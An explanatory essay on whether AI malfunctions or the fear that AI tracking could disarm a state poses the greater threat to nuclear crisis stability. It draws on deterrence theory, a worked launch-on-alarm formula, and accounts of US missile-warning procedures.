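# AI and nuclear crisis stability: comparing the risk of malfunction with the fear of being disarmed

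## What keeps a nuclear crisis stable, and where AI enters

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a confrontation feels pressed to use nuclear weapons first. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects it because armed forces can use AI to watch for missile attacks, analyze intelligence, advise leaders, and hunt for an enemy's missiles and submarines. Analysts worry about two dangers. The first is that an AI system could fail and mislead the people who decide on nuclear use. The second is that a state could come to believe that AI lets a rival find and destroy the weapons the state needs to retaliate, and act on that fear. Judging which danger is more serious requires some deterrence theory, most of which is much older than the technology.

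### Why survival counts for more than numbers

Nuclear deterrence keeps a state from attacking by making it expect more harm from nuclear retaliation than the attack could bring in gains. The victim can retaliate only with the weapons that survive the attack. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used, and a second strike is nuclear retaliation by the surviving forces. Albert Wohlstetter made the distinction famous in 1958 with *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written for RAND, an American research institute. He argued that deterring an attack requires "a capability to strike second". Having as many bombs as the enemy is not enough, because one old bomber could destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground.

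Thirty years later, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) reached a related conclusion about the American and Soviet arsenals in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*. The types of weapon and the way each side bases them affect stability more than the totals do. For example, twenty missiles on a submarine that nobody can find are a better deterrent than two hundred bombs at one airfield. Cuts can therefore reduce stability unless they come with better basing.

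A state's retaliatory forces are the weapons it counts on for a second strike. Targeting an enemy's nuclear forces, rather than its cities or industry, is called counterforce. If a state's retaliatory forces can survive a counterforce attack, a leader who thinks one is coming can absorb it, find out what happened and respond the next day. A leader who doubts they would survive is under pressure to "use them or lose them" by launching before the enemy's warheads land, or perhaps before the enemy fires at all. The rival can see that its frightened opponent has reason to strike early, which gives the rival a reason to strike even earlier.

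Vulnerability creates this pressure only when a leader also expects an attack, and a crisis creates that expectation. A leader who is sure that no attack is coming gains little by firing and invites retaliation with everything the enemy has left.

Geist and Lohn (2018) point out in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that a state able to destroy its rival's forces may have no plan to do so, but the rival cannot be sure of that. They think a threat from precise conventional weapons would be especially destabilising, because leaders can threaten to use them far more plausibly than nuclear ones. The threatened state might give in, but it might also fire its weapons before losing them, or retaliate after a disarming strike that failed.

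### Stability against surprise, in a crisis and over the long run

Geist and Lohn separate three conditions that people often run together. First-strike stability exists when no state can attack out of the blue without serious fear of devastating retaliation. Crisis stability is about a confrontation already under way, when leaders feel they cannot be seen to back down and move nuclear forces around to send signals. Arms race stability exists when neither side has a military advantage worth exploiting, so that neither has to build in a hurry. (Usage is not uniform. An article in the *Texas National Security Review*, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the umbrella term "strategic stability" for a balance in which war comes only if someone deliberately chooses it, crisis or no crisis.)

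These conditions can conflict. The best deterrent to a surprise attack is overwhelming, automatic retaliation from secure forces. Geist and Lohn call the same arrangement "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis. It could respond to a stray missile or a misread exercise as it would to a real attack, and nobody could stop it.

Soviet leaders faced this choice late in the Cold War. They feared a strike that would kill them before they could order a reply, and reportedly considered a system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, that would automatically launch the surviving missiles if it could not reach the political leadership. According to Geist and Lohn, they seem to have rejected it for a version called Perimetr, which would give launch authority to commanders in the field but leave the final act to a person. Giving lower commanders authority in advance, for use if the leadership cannot be reached, is known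 as predelegation. Britain has a milder arrangement, in which each missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister that the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Under such schemes, an attacker cannot expect to escape retaliation by killing a government, but more people can start a nuclear war, and a broken communications link may be mistaken for the government's destruction.

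Arms race stability is a further complication. Geist and Lohn give the example of American interest in tracking the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power. Russia and China worry that such tracking, once improved, would also put their own more sophisticated forces at risk. A programme can set off a race even if it does not work, as missile defence demonstrated.

### Silos, trucks and submarines

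States protect their retaliatory forces by hardening them, hiding them and keeping more than one kind. Silo missiles sit in reinforced underground shafts whose positions the enemy knows. Missiles long ago became accurate enough to undermine the protection of a silo, so in a large attack a state would save its silo missiles mainly by launching them before the enemy's warheads arrive.

Russia and China have mobile launchers, which are large trucks that each carry a nuclear missile. Crews drive them in short bursts between tunnels, bridges and camouflage netting, preferably at night or under cloud. The United States has none because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on the highways, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast. Missile submarines stay submerged for months across a vast area of ocean, and Britain relies on them alone. Bombers are easier to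 find because they sit at known bases, but on warning their crews can fly them elsewhere without attacking anyone.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US Congress by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, examines when a leader would have to decide whether to fire weapons or lose them. A leader would face this decision if warning had arrived that the weapons were under threat, nobody could move them to safety, and there was time to order and carry out a launch. American silo missiles meet all three conditions. Submarines on patrol do not, and the study found no credible threat to them at the time. Even for the silo missiles, the pressure to launch would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, because otherwise hundreds of missiles and the submarines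 would remain.

Hidden nuclear forces allow a leader to wait during a crisis. A technology for finding them would therefore make the crisis less stable well before anyone used it to destroy them, because it would make waiting look unsafe.

### From sensor to order

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications through which a state decides on nuclear use, orders it and carries it out. It begins with early warning, in which satellites, radars and analysts detect and assess a possible missile attack. The American system is the best documented. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) laid out minute by minute how it would work during an attack by Russian land-based missiles.

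| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust and alert warning teams |
| 4 | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and call in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, explains the threat and the options and recommends one |
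| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates, may consult others, and decides |
| 17–17.5 | The president tells the Pentagon war room the choice and proves their identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order's codes, then target and unlock their missiles |
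| 22–27 | Silo missiles fire |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |
| 35–40 | Submarines begin to fire |

The president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. The president gives the order using the "football", a suitcase of communications equipment that a military aide always keeps nearby (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

By Blair's figures, the last silo missile launches at most a few minutes before the first warhead lands, and possibly just as it lands, so a president who takes five more minutes to think risks losing part of the silo force. The submarines fire after the attack has arrived and lose nothing if the president waits. Blair gives the president about seven minutes, including time spent listening to briefers. Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, estimates that the president has two or three minutes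 at best to weigh options. The briefing time may explain part of the gap.

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968 described it as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles that might hit the silos first, according to the National Security Archive (2019), and the Carter and Reagan administrations brought it into the official war plan. Chambers and colleagues stress that it is an option, and that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. They also object to describing the process as a conveyor belt, since a president can ask for more information, review the options again, or do nothing.

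A sensor warning goes through several checks. Analysts weigh the data against the international situation, and two independent sources that work on different physical principles, normally infrared and radar, must confirm it. In Blair's sequence, though, the radar evidence arrives only after the president has joined the conference, so the most valuable check takes place in the same minutes in which the president must decide.

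The checks also vary with circumstances. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a 2011 American rulebook for missile warning. The rulebook divides the work into detecting an event, distinguishing threats from harmless launches, and notifying command centres. According to the rulebook, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Warning for forces in a regional theatre is designed to allow more false reports in exchange for speed, while warning of an attack on North America is supposed to be nearly free of error. Both rely on the same satellites. In peacetime an operator in the theatre system must act twice to release a missile report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce that to once.

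### Where AI comes in

The ambition to use AI here goes back decades. The Soviet early-warning system that falsely reported an American attack in 1983 used conventional computing, and the closest Cold War precedent was probably an American project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which the Pentagon began in 1988. American officials were then worried about Soviet mobile missiles. The writer of one official memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, complained that American analysts rated Soviet mobile targets as very survivable and similar American systems as not very survivable. Geist and Lohn describe a plan to have expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans against the mobile missiles, for bomber crews to carry out.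 Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describes a broader aim of rewriting war plans even under attack, cutting a full revision from eighteen months to three days and retargeting from eight hours to three minutes. The technology of the day could not meet such goals, but the hunt for hidden forces did not depend on it. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, a study of American intelligence during and after the Cold War, credits the United States with important successes in tracking submarines and mobile missiles, and concludes that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit.

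Today AI could enter at nearly every point of the chain. In early warning, a trained algorithm might recognise a launch sooner than existing systems do. But, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out, developers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks because there is no large record of real ones. Satellites and intercepts already produce more intelligence data than human analysts can review, and AI can search it. The same software that gives leaders a picture of the battlefield can also look for launchers and submarines.

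Decision-support software is used closer to the decision. It sorts information, makes forecasts or suggests options, but does not decide. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues reported that a president short of time would probably be briefed by voice or video conference, and that the US Air Force was leading work on a better tool. Planning software could adapt strike options as a war develops, much as the 1988 project intended. AI can help defend the networks that carry orders, but it can also help an enemy break into them, and Winter-Levy regards this as the hardest part to assess. The last category is uncrewed delivery systems such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean and evade defences.

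Most of AI's influence on nuclear decisions will probably be indirect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a US lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal nuclear command systems, but considered it all but certain that AI would be used in neighbouring systems, such as ordinary intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and the language models that staff use to draft assessments. Leaders might then act on information without knowing that AI had shaped it. The usual safeguard, a human in the loop, requires a person to make or approve the decision to use nuclear weapons, but does little about AI's influence on the steps before that decision.

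### Two routes to nuclear use

The malfunction route starts when an AI system produces a wrong output, or when people trust it where they should not, whether by accident or because an enemy has interfered. The error misinforms leaders, who then order something the facts would not have justified. It may be a false alarm, a warning of an attack that is not happening, or a missed attack, a real one that the warning system fails to report. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it conflicts with one's own evidence or training, makes both kinds of error harder to catch.

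Chambers and colleagues think a massive launch against a phantom attack is extremely unlikely. They worry more about leaders misreading an enemy's strike, or its purpose, during a real war. A confidently worded but mistaken AI summary could contribute to such a misreading without any alarm sounding.

The perceived-vulnerability route can begin even when every machine works properly. A rival builds, or appears to build, AI that can track mobile launchers and submarines. The other state comes to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the rival could destroy most of its retaliatory forces. To make sure it can still use them, it prepares to launch on warning, delegates launch authority in advance or considers striking first. Then, in a crisis, it fires early, or the rival fires early because it expects the other state to do so. Geist and Lohn believe Russia has already moved partway along this route.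 Fear that its mobile missiles are vulnerable seems to have turned its leaders back towards large silo missiles, and towards launching during an attack instead of riding it out.

Whether the tracking works matters little on this route, so long as the other side thinks it does. Geist and Lohn suggest that a nearly effective capability might be more dangerous than one that already works, perhaps because the threatened state would still have weapons to fire.

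The routes can overlap. A tracking system might malfunction and wrongly report that it has located every enemy submarine, emboldening its owner and making the enemy fear being disarmed. Or a state that fears for its forces might already have moved to launch on warning when a false alarm comes in. Its leader would then have no more time to decide than the president Blair describes, and perhaps no submarines to fall back on.

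## How to compare the two risks: alarms, fear and the decision to launch

A malfunction and the fear of being disarmed both lead to someone choosing whether to fire nuclear weapons or wait. The two risks can be compared because each changes something in that choice. A little mathematics shows what each one changes, but it cannot determine what counts as "more serious".

### What "more serious" can mean

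The most natural way to compare the two risks is to ask which is more likely to end in nuclear war. Past cases can't settle this, because AI has never caused a nuclear launch, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concedes that the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist. The time period also matters. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, defines stability as the probability that no first strike happens over a long period, such as a century, because a small risk that states run many times can become a large one. If a danger has a 1 percent chance of causing war in each crisis, it has about an 18 percent chance of doing so at least once in twenty crises.

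A less likely danger may be the more serious one if it would lead to a larger war. A leader who believes hundreds of missiles are on their way may fire hundreds back, while one who misreads a single conventional strike may fire only one weapon. A state that expects to lose its forces has a reason to fire many of them at once, but the most frightened state may be one with few weapons. The scale of the war therefore depends at least as much on which states are in the crisis as on how the war starts.

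Timing is a third consideration. Faulty software can mislead leaders as soon as armed forces start to rely on it. Reliable tracking of submarines might take decades or never arrive, and the expert workshops behind Geist and Lohn looked ahead as far as 2040. But leaders could fear being disarmed well before the technology exists, because they need only believe that tracking works.

The last consideration is whether anyone can notice the danger and correct it in time. A false alarm is disproved within about half an hour, when no warheads land, so a leader who can wait will learn the truth. The fear of being disarmed can last indefinitely, because nothing that happens in peacetime proves that a submarine is safe, and a rival that could find it would be unlikely to say so. But this fear tends to build over years and to show in a state's doctrine and purchases, which gives other governments time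 to respond, whereas a software fault can stay hidden until a crisis.

### The burglar on the stairs

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how fear alone might start a war. He published it as a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and then as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Each therefore has a motive to fire first, because he fears that the other will shoot in self-defence.

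Schelling wanted to know whether this spiral could happen between two people who reason well. He first considered assigning a probability to each step: the chance that the other side wants to attack, the chance that it thinks we do, the chance that it thinks we think it does, and so on. He gave this up because there was no rule for calculating the later probabilities, so each one would be a new guess.

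He then built a game in which each side values peace at 1, a simultaneous attack at 0, a successful surprise attack at *h* and being surprised at −*h*. In his example *h* is 0.5, so both sides prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack. Each side also has some probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, accident or a hidden preference for war, and both sides know these probabilities. A side gains by attacking only if the other's probability exceeds 1 − *h*, or 0.5 in this example. With both probabilities at 0.2, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If one side's probability rises to 0.8, the other does better by attacking. The first side can see this, so it attacks too.

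In this game, one side's fear does not increase the other's. Either one side's basic probability of attacking is high enough to justify an immediate strike, or neither side has a reason to strike and both know it. However, this result depends on both sides knowing the probabilities, which no government would in a real crisis.

The spiral reappeared when Schelling assumed that fear changes the chance of an attack gradually. Two nervous people behave this way naturally. Each becomes more likely to shoot as his fear grows, and seeing this in the other frightens him further. A committee can behave the same way if its members have different thresholds for voting to attack and the outcome depends partly on who is present.

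A warning system has the same effect even when everyone is calm. It can miss an attacking aircraft or mistake a seagull for one, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will sensibly tell its operators to raise the alarm on less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. Its rival, now in more danger, usually has reason to do the same. Depending on the numbers, this process may stabilize or keep escalating. Even if it stabilizes, both sides are worse off than if they had kept less sensitive systems.

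Rivals would find it hard to agree on how sensitive their warning systems should be. Sensitivity depends partly on instructions to operators, such as how long to wait to be sure, and a rival cannot inspect those. Nor could it inspect a threshold set in software. Schelling also warned that better warning technology does not always help. If a system gives fewer false alarms at any given sensitivity, its owner may be tempted to make it more sensitive and may end up with more false alarms than before.

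Schelling's remedy was to protect each side's weapons, so that neither would need to react quickly to a possible false alarm.

### How sure is sure enough?

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, asked how sure a leader would have to be of an enemy attack before striking first looked better than waiting. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this probability the critical risk. It depends on how the leader values three outcomes: no war (N), striking first (F) and striking second (S). If the chance of an enemy attack is *q*, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) × N + *q* × S on average, and striking first is worth F. The two are equal when

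*q* = (N − F) / (N − S)

The top line is what the leader gives up by starting a war that might never have come, and the bottom line is what the leader loses by waiting if the enemy attacks. Suppose peace is worth 100 and striking second is worth 0. If striking first is worth 20, the leader should wait unless the chance of an attack is above 80 percent. If the enemy's forces become easier to destroy, and the value of striking first rises to 70, that threshold falls to 30 percent.

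Ellsberg used the idea to criticise a plan to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would add little to retaliation, despite seeming to strengthen deterrence, because Soviet forces could easily destroy them in a surprise attack. But they would add a great deal to an American first strike. Striking second would therefore become much worse for Soviet leaders, which would lower their critical risk, and they would also have more reason to expect an American strike. Ellsberg warned that when the critical risk is low, a strike could seem rational even in response to the ambiguous signs "generated periodically by any warning system". AI used to find mobile launchers would have much the same effect, since it too is more useful for a first strike than for retaliation.

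Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, and David Thaler combined both sides' positions into a single number in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). Kent explained the method in a memoir that RAND published in 2008. The analyst first works out which of the victim's weapons an attacker would destroy, starting with the easiest targets: submarines in port, then bombers on the ground, then silo missiles. Searching the ocean for submarines on patrol comes last because it gives the poorest return. The analyst then estimates how much damage each side could do with its remaining weapons, and calculates a cost:

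cost = damage to oneself + 0.3 × (1 − damage to the enemy)

The 0.3 reflects an assumption that a state cares more about limiting its own losses than about inflicting them on the enemy. If each side loses 70 percent of what it values, each side's cost is 0.70 + 0.09, or 0.79. For each side, the analyst divides the cost of striking first by the cost of striking second, and multiplies the two ratios. An index of 1 means that neither side gains anything by going first. If going first would halve the cost for both sides, the index is 0.25.

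By this measure the American and Soviet forces of the 1980s were fairly stable, as Kent and colleagues had concluded in 1988. Sending submarines to sea and mobile missiles out of their garrisons during a crisis raised the stability index, although many expected such moves to make war more likely. Partial missile defences on both sides lowered it, because they could stop a weakened retaliation but not a full first strike, which gave an advantage to whoever struck first. This is another reason to take seriously Geist and Lohn's suspicion that a nearly effective capability may be more dangerous than a fully effective one.

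Kent deliberately restricted the index to the structure and readiness of the forces. He put stress, wrong information and misjudged intentions under the wider heading of crisis stability, which he did not think anyone could quantify. The index therefore covers the conditions that create the fear of being disarmed, but not malfunction. It also uses what the forces could actually do, so an analyst studying perceived vulnerability would have to substitute the frightened state's own estimates.

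### One leader, one alarm

A model that covers both dangers needs an alarm that may be false. The one below is only an illustration, with invented numbers that do not describe any country. A leader in a crisis sees an alarm and must either launch or wait. Six quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance of an attack during the crisis, as the leader judged it before the alarm.
- *s* is the chance that a real attack would trigger the alarm.
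- *f* is the chance that the alarm sounds during the crisis when there is no attack.
- *v* is the share of the retaliatory forces that the leader would lose by waiting.
- *D* is the value the leader places on the whole of those forces.
- *W* is the loss from starting a nuclear war by mistake.

A real attack with an alarm has probability *p* × *s*, and a false alarm has probability (1 − *p*) × *f*. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the attack is real. If it is real, waiting costs *vD*. If it is not, launching costs *W*. The leader does better by launching when the odds multiplied by *vD* exceed *W*, which gives the rule:

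launch if [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*s* / *f*) > *W* / (*vD*)

A footnote in Schelling's chapter contains a formula of the same form. It compares the odds of an attack with the harm from wrongly attacking divided by the harm from wrongly waiting. The table applies the rule with *W* = *D* and *s* = 0.95.

| Chance of attack before the alarm (*p*) | Chance of a false alarm (*f*) | Share lost by waiting (*v*) | Odds that the attack is real | Odds needed to launch | Choice |
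|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 10 | Wait |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 9.6 | 2 | Launch |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00095 | 10 | Wait |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00095 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 96 | 10 | Launch |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 | 96 | No odds are enough | Wait |

In the first two rows, the leader sees the same alarm and believes the attack is about 91 percent likely to be real. The leader waits if their forces are secure and launches if they are vulnerable. In the next two rows, the leader thought before the alarm that the chance of an attack was one in a million, as a leader might in calm times. The alarm is then almost certainly false, and even a leader with vulnerable forces dismisses it.

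In the fifth row, the system now gives a tenth as many false alarms, but the leader believes the ones that remain. With *v* at 0.1, this change raises the chance of a mistaken launch from zero to about one in 10,000 per crisis. With *v* at 0.5, the leader would have acted on the alarm anyway, so the same change cuts the chance from about one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Whether a more accurate warning system makes a mistaken launch less likely therefore depends on how vulnerable its owner feels. If the leader loses nothing by waiting, as in the last row, no alarm justifies launching, however reliable it is.

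### What each route changes in the formula

A malfunction mostly affects the left side of the rule, the odds that the attack is real. The worst case is when the leader misjudges how reliable the system is. Suppose the leader believes that *f* is 0.0001 when it is really 0.01, perhaps because the developers tested the software only on simulated attacks. The leader calculates odds of 96 and launches even with *v* at 0.1. The true odds are just under 1, so the alarm is slightly more likely to be false than real, and a leader who knew this would wait even with half the force at stake. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that such overconfidence will be most common early in a technology's life.

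AI can also mislead a leader before any alarm sounds. If a faulty intelligence summary raises *p* from 0.001 to 0.01, the odds after an alarm rise from about 1:1 to 9.6:1, which is enough to make the vulnerable leader launch.

A second sensor can protect against such errors if it is independent of the first. If two independent systems, each with the table's original reliability, both report an attack during the crisis, the odds that the attack is real rise from 9.6 to about 9,100. But if the same software processes both signals, one fault could produce both reports. The second report would then add almost no evidence, but the leader would treat it as near proof.

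The opposite error, a missed attack, means a lower *s*. No alarm sounds, so the leader has nothing to decide, and the harm depends on *v*.

Perceived vulnerability affects the right side. If the leader believes that *v* is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the odds needed to launch fall from 10 to 2. With *f* at 0.001, the leader will then act on an alarm if the estimate of *p* before the alarm was above about 0.2 percent, rather than 1 percent. The fear can also raise *p*, because a leader who thinks a rival could disarm the country has more reason to expect it to try. It may even raise *f*, if the state makes its warning system more sensitive, as in Schelling's account, or accepts more risk from automation.

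Fear is less likely to lead to a launch when there is no alarm. Without one, a leader with *v* at 0.5 needs odds of 2, or a belief that an attack is at least 67 percent likely, before launching, whereas with an alarm a prior belief of 1 percent is more than enough. In this model, fear is therefore harmful mainly because it makes leaders act on alarms they would otherwise have waited out.

### Where the model breaks down

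Setting *W* equal to *D* was convenient but probably unrealistic, because *W* includes the cities the war would destroy, while *D* is only the value of some weapons. If *W* is ten times *D*, the leader facing odds of 9.6 waits even when waiting would mean losing the entire force. If *W* is a hundred times *D*, even odds of 96 are too low to justify launching. A leader who weighs the losses this way would hardly ever launch on an alarm, and both risks would be much smaller than those in the table.

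Other considerations favor launching. The model includes only the weapons that launching would save, whereas Kent's cost also includes the damage a state avoids by destroying enemy weapons first. This gives a leader another reason to launch early if many of those weapons are still on the ground. A leader who has decided that total war is coming anyway will also put *W* close to zero, believing there is no peace left to lose.

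Davis thought this kind of fatalism was a more plausible cause of a first strike than calculation. He wrote short stories that ended in a first strike, compared them with psychological research on how people make mistakes, and sorted the reasoning into a tree of possible causes. Most of the branches involved desperation. The leader "feels compulsions more than he sees incentives", and becomes convinced that war is imminent or that the enemy will almost certainly strike unless he strikes first. People under stress also fix on the worst case, build up the option they already prefer, and resist information that does not fit. Davis called the study a think piece, and its stories are not evidence of how often this would happen. But the study gives good reason to doubt that a frightened leader would lower *p* when the facts called for it.

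Davis also found grounds for optimism in political leaders, who are seldom overawed by technical military calculations, usually seek a range of advice, and care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. He thought analysts generally give the vulnerability of forces too much weight compared with these human factors. If he was right, a change in *v* would matter less in practice than in the formula.

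The rule's most important failure occurs when a state loses nothing by waiting. The rule then forbids launching, but a rule for sensible leaders does not prevent accidents. Schelling pointed out that even a government of cool-headed people is an imperfect decision system. What it does in a crisis may depend on who is present, which studies they have finished, and how a subordinate uses delegated authority. A commander might panic, misunderstand an order, or follow a procedure written for a more vulnerable force. Secure forces remove the best reason to act on a false alarm, but a malfunction could still lead a state with nothing to fear from waiting to use nuclear weapons.

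## How an AI error could travel from a sensor to a launch decision

An error would have to get past several computers and people before it could lead to a nuclear launch. The danger of an AI malfunction therefore depends on where armed forces use AI along that path and whether the checks that have caught older kinds of error would also catch AI errors.

### How much AI is in use

Two accounts from 2026 seem to conflict. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which cares more about planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They say work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. Three months later, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI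 was already moving into intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise.

Much of the difference comes from what each source counts as nuclear work. Scharre and Depp treat intelligence analysis as a priority competing with nuclear work, while Williams includes it in nuclear work because the same analysis would inform a leader in a nuclear crisis. Both accounts fit Shanahan's expectation that AI will reach nuclear decisions mainly through neighbouring systems.

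The American AI projects closest to missile warning appear to be at an early stage. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the Space Force weed out false missile tracks. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, asked companies to propose AI that could turn "fragmented sensor data" into a constantly updated picture of those threats. This request shows what the Pentagon wants, not what it has. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*, the Air Force also wants a single AI interface for the maintenance records of its Minuteman silo missiles, which are spread across about 60 disconnected systems. A mistake in that interface would be far removed from a launch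 decision.

U.S. military officials support using AI in nuclear command but promise to keep people in control. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to people. A later commander, Correll, said that the first nation to harness AI responsibly for sensing, planning and command would have a "possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. The officers in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* hoped that AI would speed up decisions and help orders arrive quickly and securely, but insisted that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons.

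Other nuclear states have made less public. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), which covers China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, notes that nuclear command systems already use some techniques that fall under the broad label of AI. It warns that fear of falling behind could push these states to adopt newer techniques before anyone has verified that they are reliable. Russia has shown the most interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo, and Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed bombers. China, Britain and France have, like the United States, endorsed human control over nuclear use, but these pledges reveal little about the software that shapes what the humans see. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, will find automation more tempting because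 their forces are more vulnerable, but it does not report that either has built such systems.

### A classifier misreads a signal

Suppose a warning satellite records a patch of heat. A classifier, software that sorts signals into categories, labels it as a missile launch or as something else. A machine-learning classifier derives its rules from examples, and its examples of nuclear attacks are simulated. Test flights and space launches provide real data on single rockets, but not on hundreds of missiles at once, above a battlefield full of fires, with some of the sensors damaged.

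A classifier that performs very well on signals resembling its training examples can perform poorly on unfamiliar ones, with no sign that its performance has dropped. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) treats some of the risks as inherent in machine learning, so better engineering may not remove them all. An enemy could also try to deceive the sensors or tamper with the software, possibly in ways that ordinary testing would not reveal.

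The Soviet false alarm of 1983 began in a satellite system called Oko. The usual explanation is that the system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the exhaust of American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so, rather than reporting an attack. Like any false alarm of a missile attack, the alarm could have stayed believable for only about half an hour.

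A mistake by one satellite system should not get far. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describe three levels of American response, each with its own conference call:

1. A warning from one type of sensor prompts a Missile Display Conference, and operators investigate.
2. If a second type of sensor confirms the warning, officers call a Threat Assessment Conference.
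3. If the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning command, has high confidence in the threat, it calls a Missile Attack Conference and briefs the president.

Dual confirmation, the requirement that two kinds of sensor detect an attack, is the strongest barrier against a misreading. Sunlight on a cloud, for example, should fool the satellites but not the radars. But dual confirmation protects only against errors about missiles in flight. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues, from contracting records and commanders' remarks, that AI is entering systems that predict launches before they happen. If that is correct, a false prediction would be harder to disprove than a false detection, because radar cannot check a prediction about a missile that has not been launched.

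Dual confirmation also weakens in a crisis. The study's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) quotes an earlier book by Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Signs of attack from any two of the three justified high confidence. In a severe crisis, intelligence would already point towards war, so a warning from one sensor would be enough for high confidence. NORAD was also prepared to count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it. Russian procedures seem to loosen in a similar way. They allow a warning based on radar alone, though with stricter criteria for identifying the target.

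These accounts rest largely on Cold War practice, and the current rules may differ. But there is still a reason to relax the requirement, because waiting for a second type of sensor leaves less time to decide. In the central estimates of Barrett and colleagues' model, American leaders facing an attack by land-based missiles have about 20 minutes to decide after a warning from one type of sensor, and about 15 if they wait for both. Russian leaders have about 16 and 11. If a submarine fires a missile from close by, Russian leaders have effectively no time, whether or not they wait for the second warning.

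If intelligence can supply half of the confirmation, a faulty AI summary could too. An analyst's software might overstate the chance of an attack, and a satellite classifier might make an unrelated mistake the next day. Neither error would be enough alone, but together they could appear to confirm an attack.

### Software merges the reports

The next step is to combine satellite data, radar tracks and intelligence into one picture, which is roughly what the Defense Innovation Unit wants AI to do. Two of these sources may look independent when they are not. They might use models trained on the same simulations, or draw on the same faulty database. A satellite alert might also point the radar software to an area and cause it to accept weaker evidence there, so the radar's "confirmation" would partly repeat the original alert.

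Shanahan expects such errors to cascade, so that a small mistake in one system has much larger effects after several other systems have used its output. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command and communications systems, and he thinks no simulation can capture how the whole nuclear command system would behave in a real crisis.

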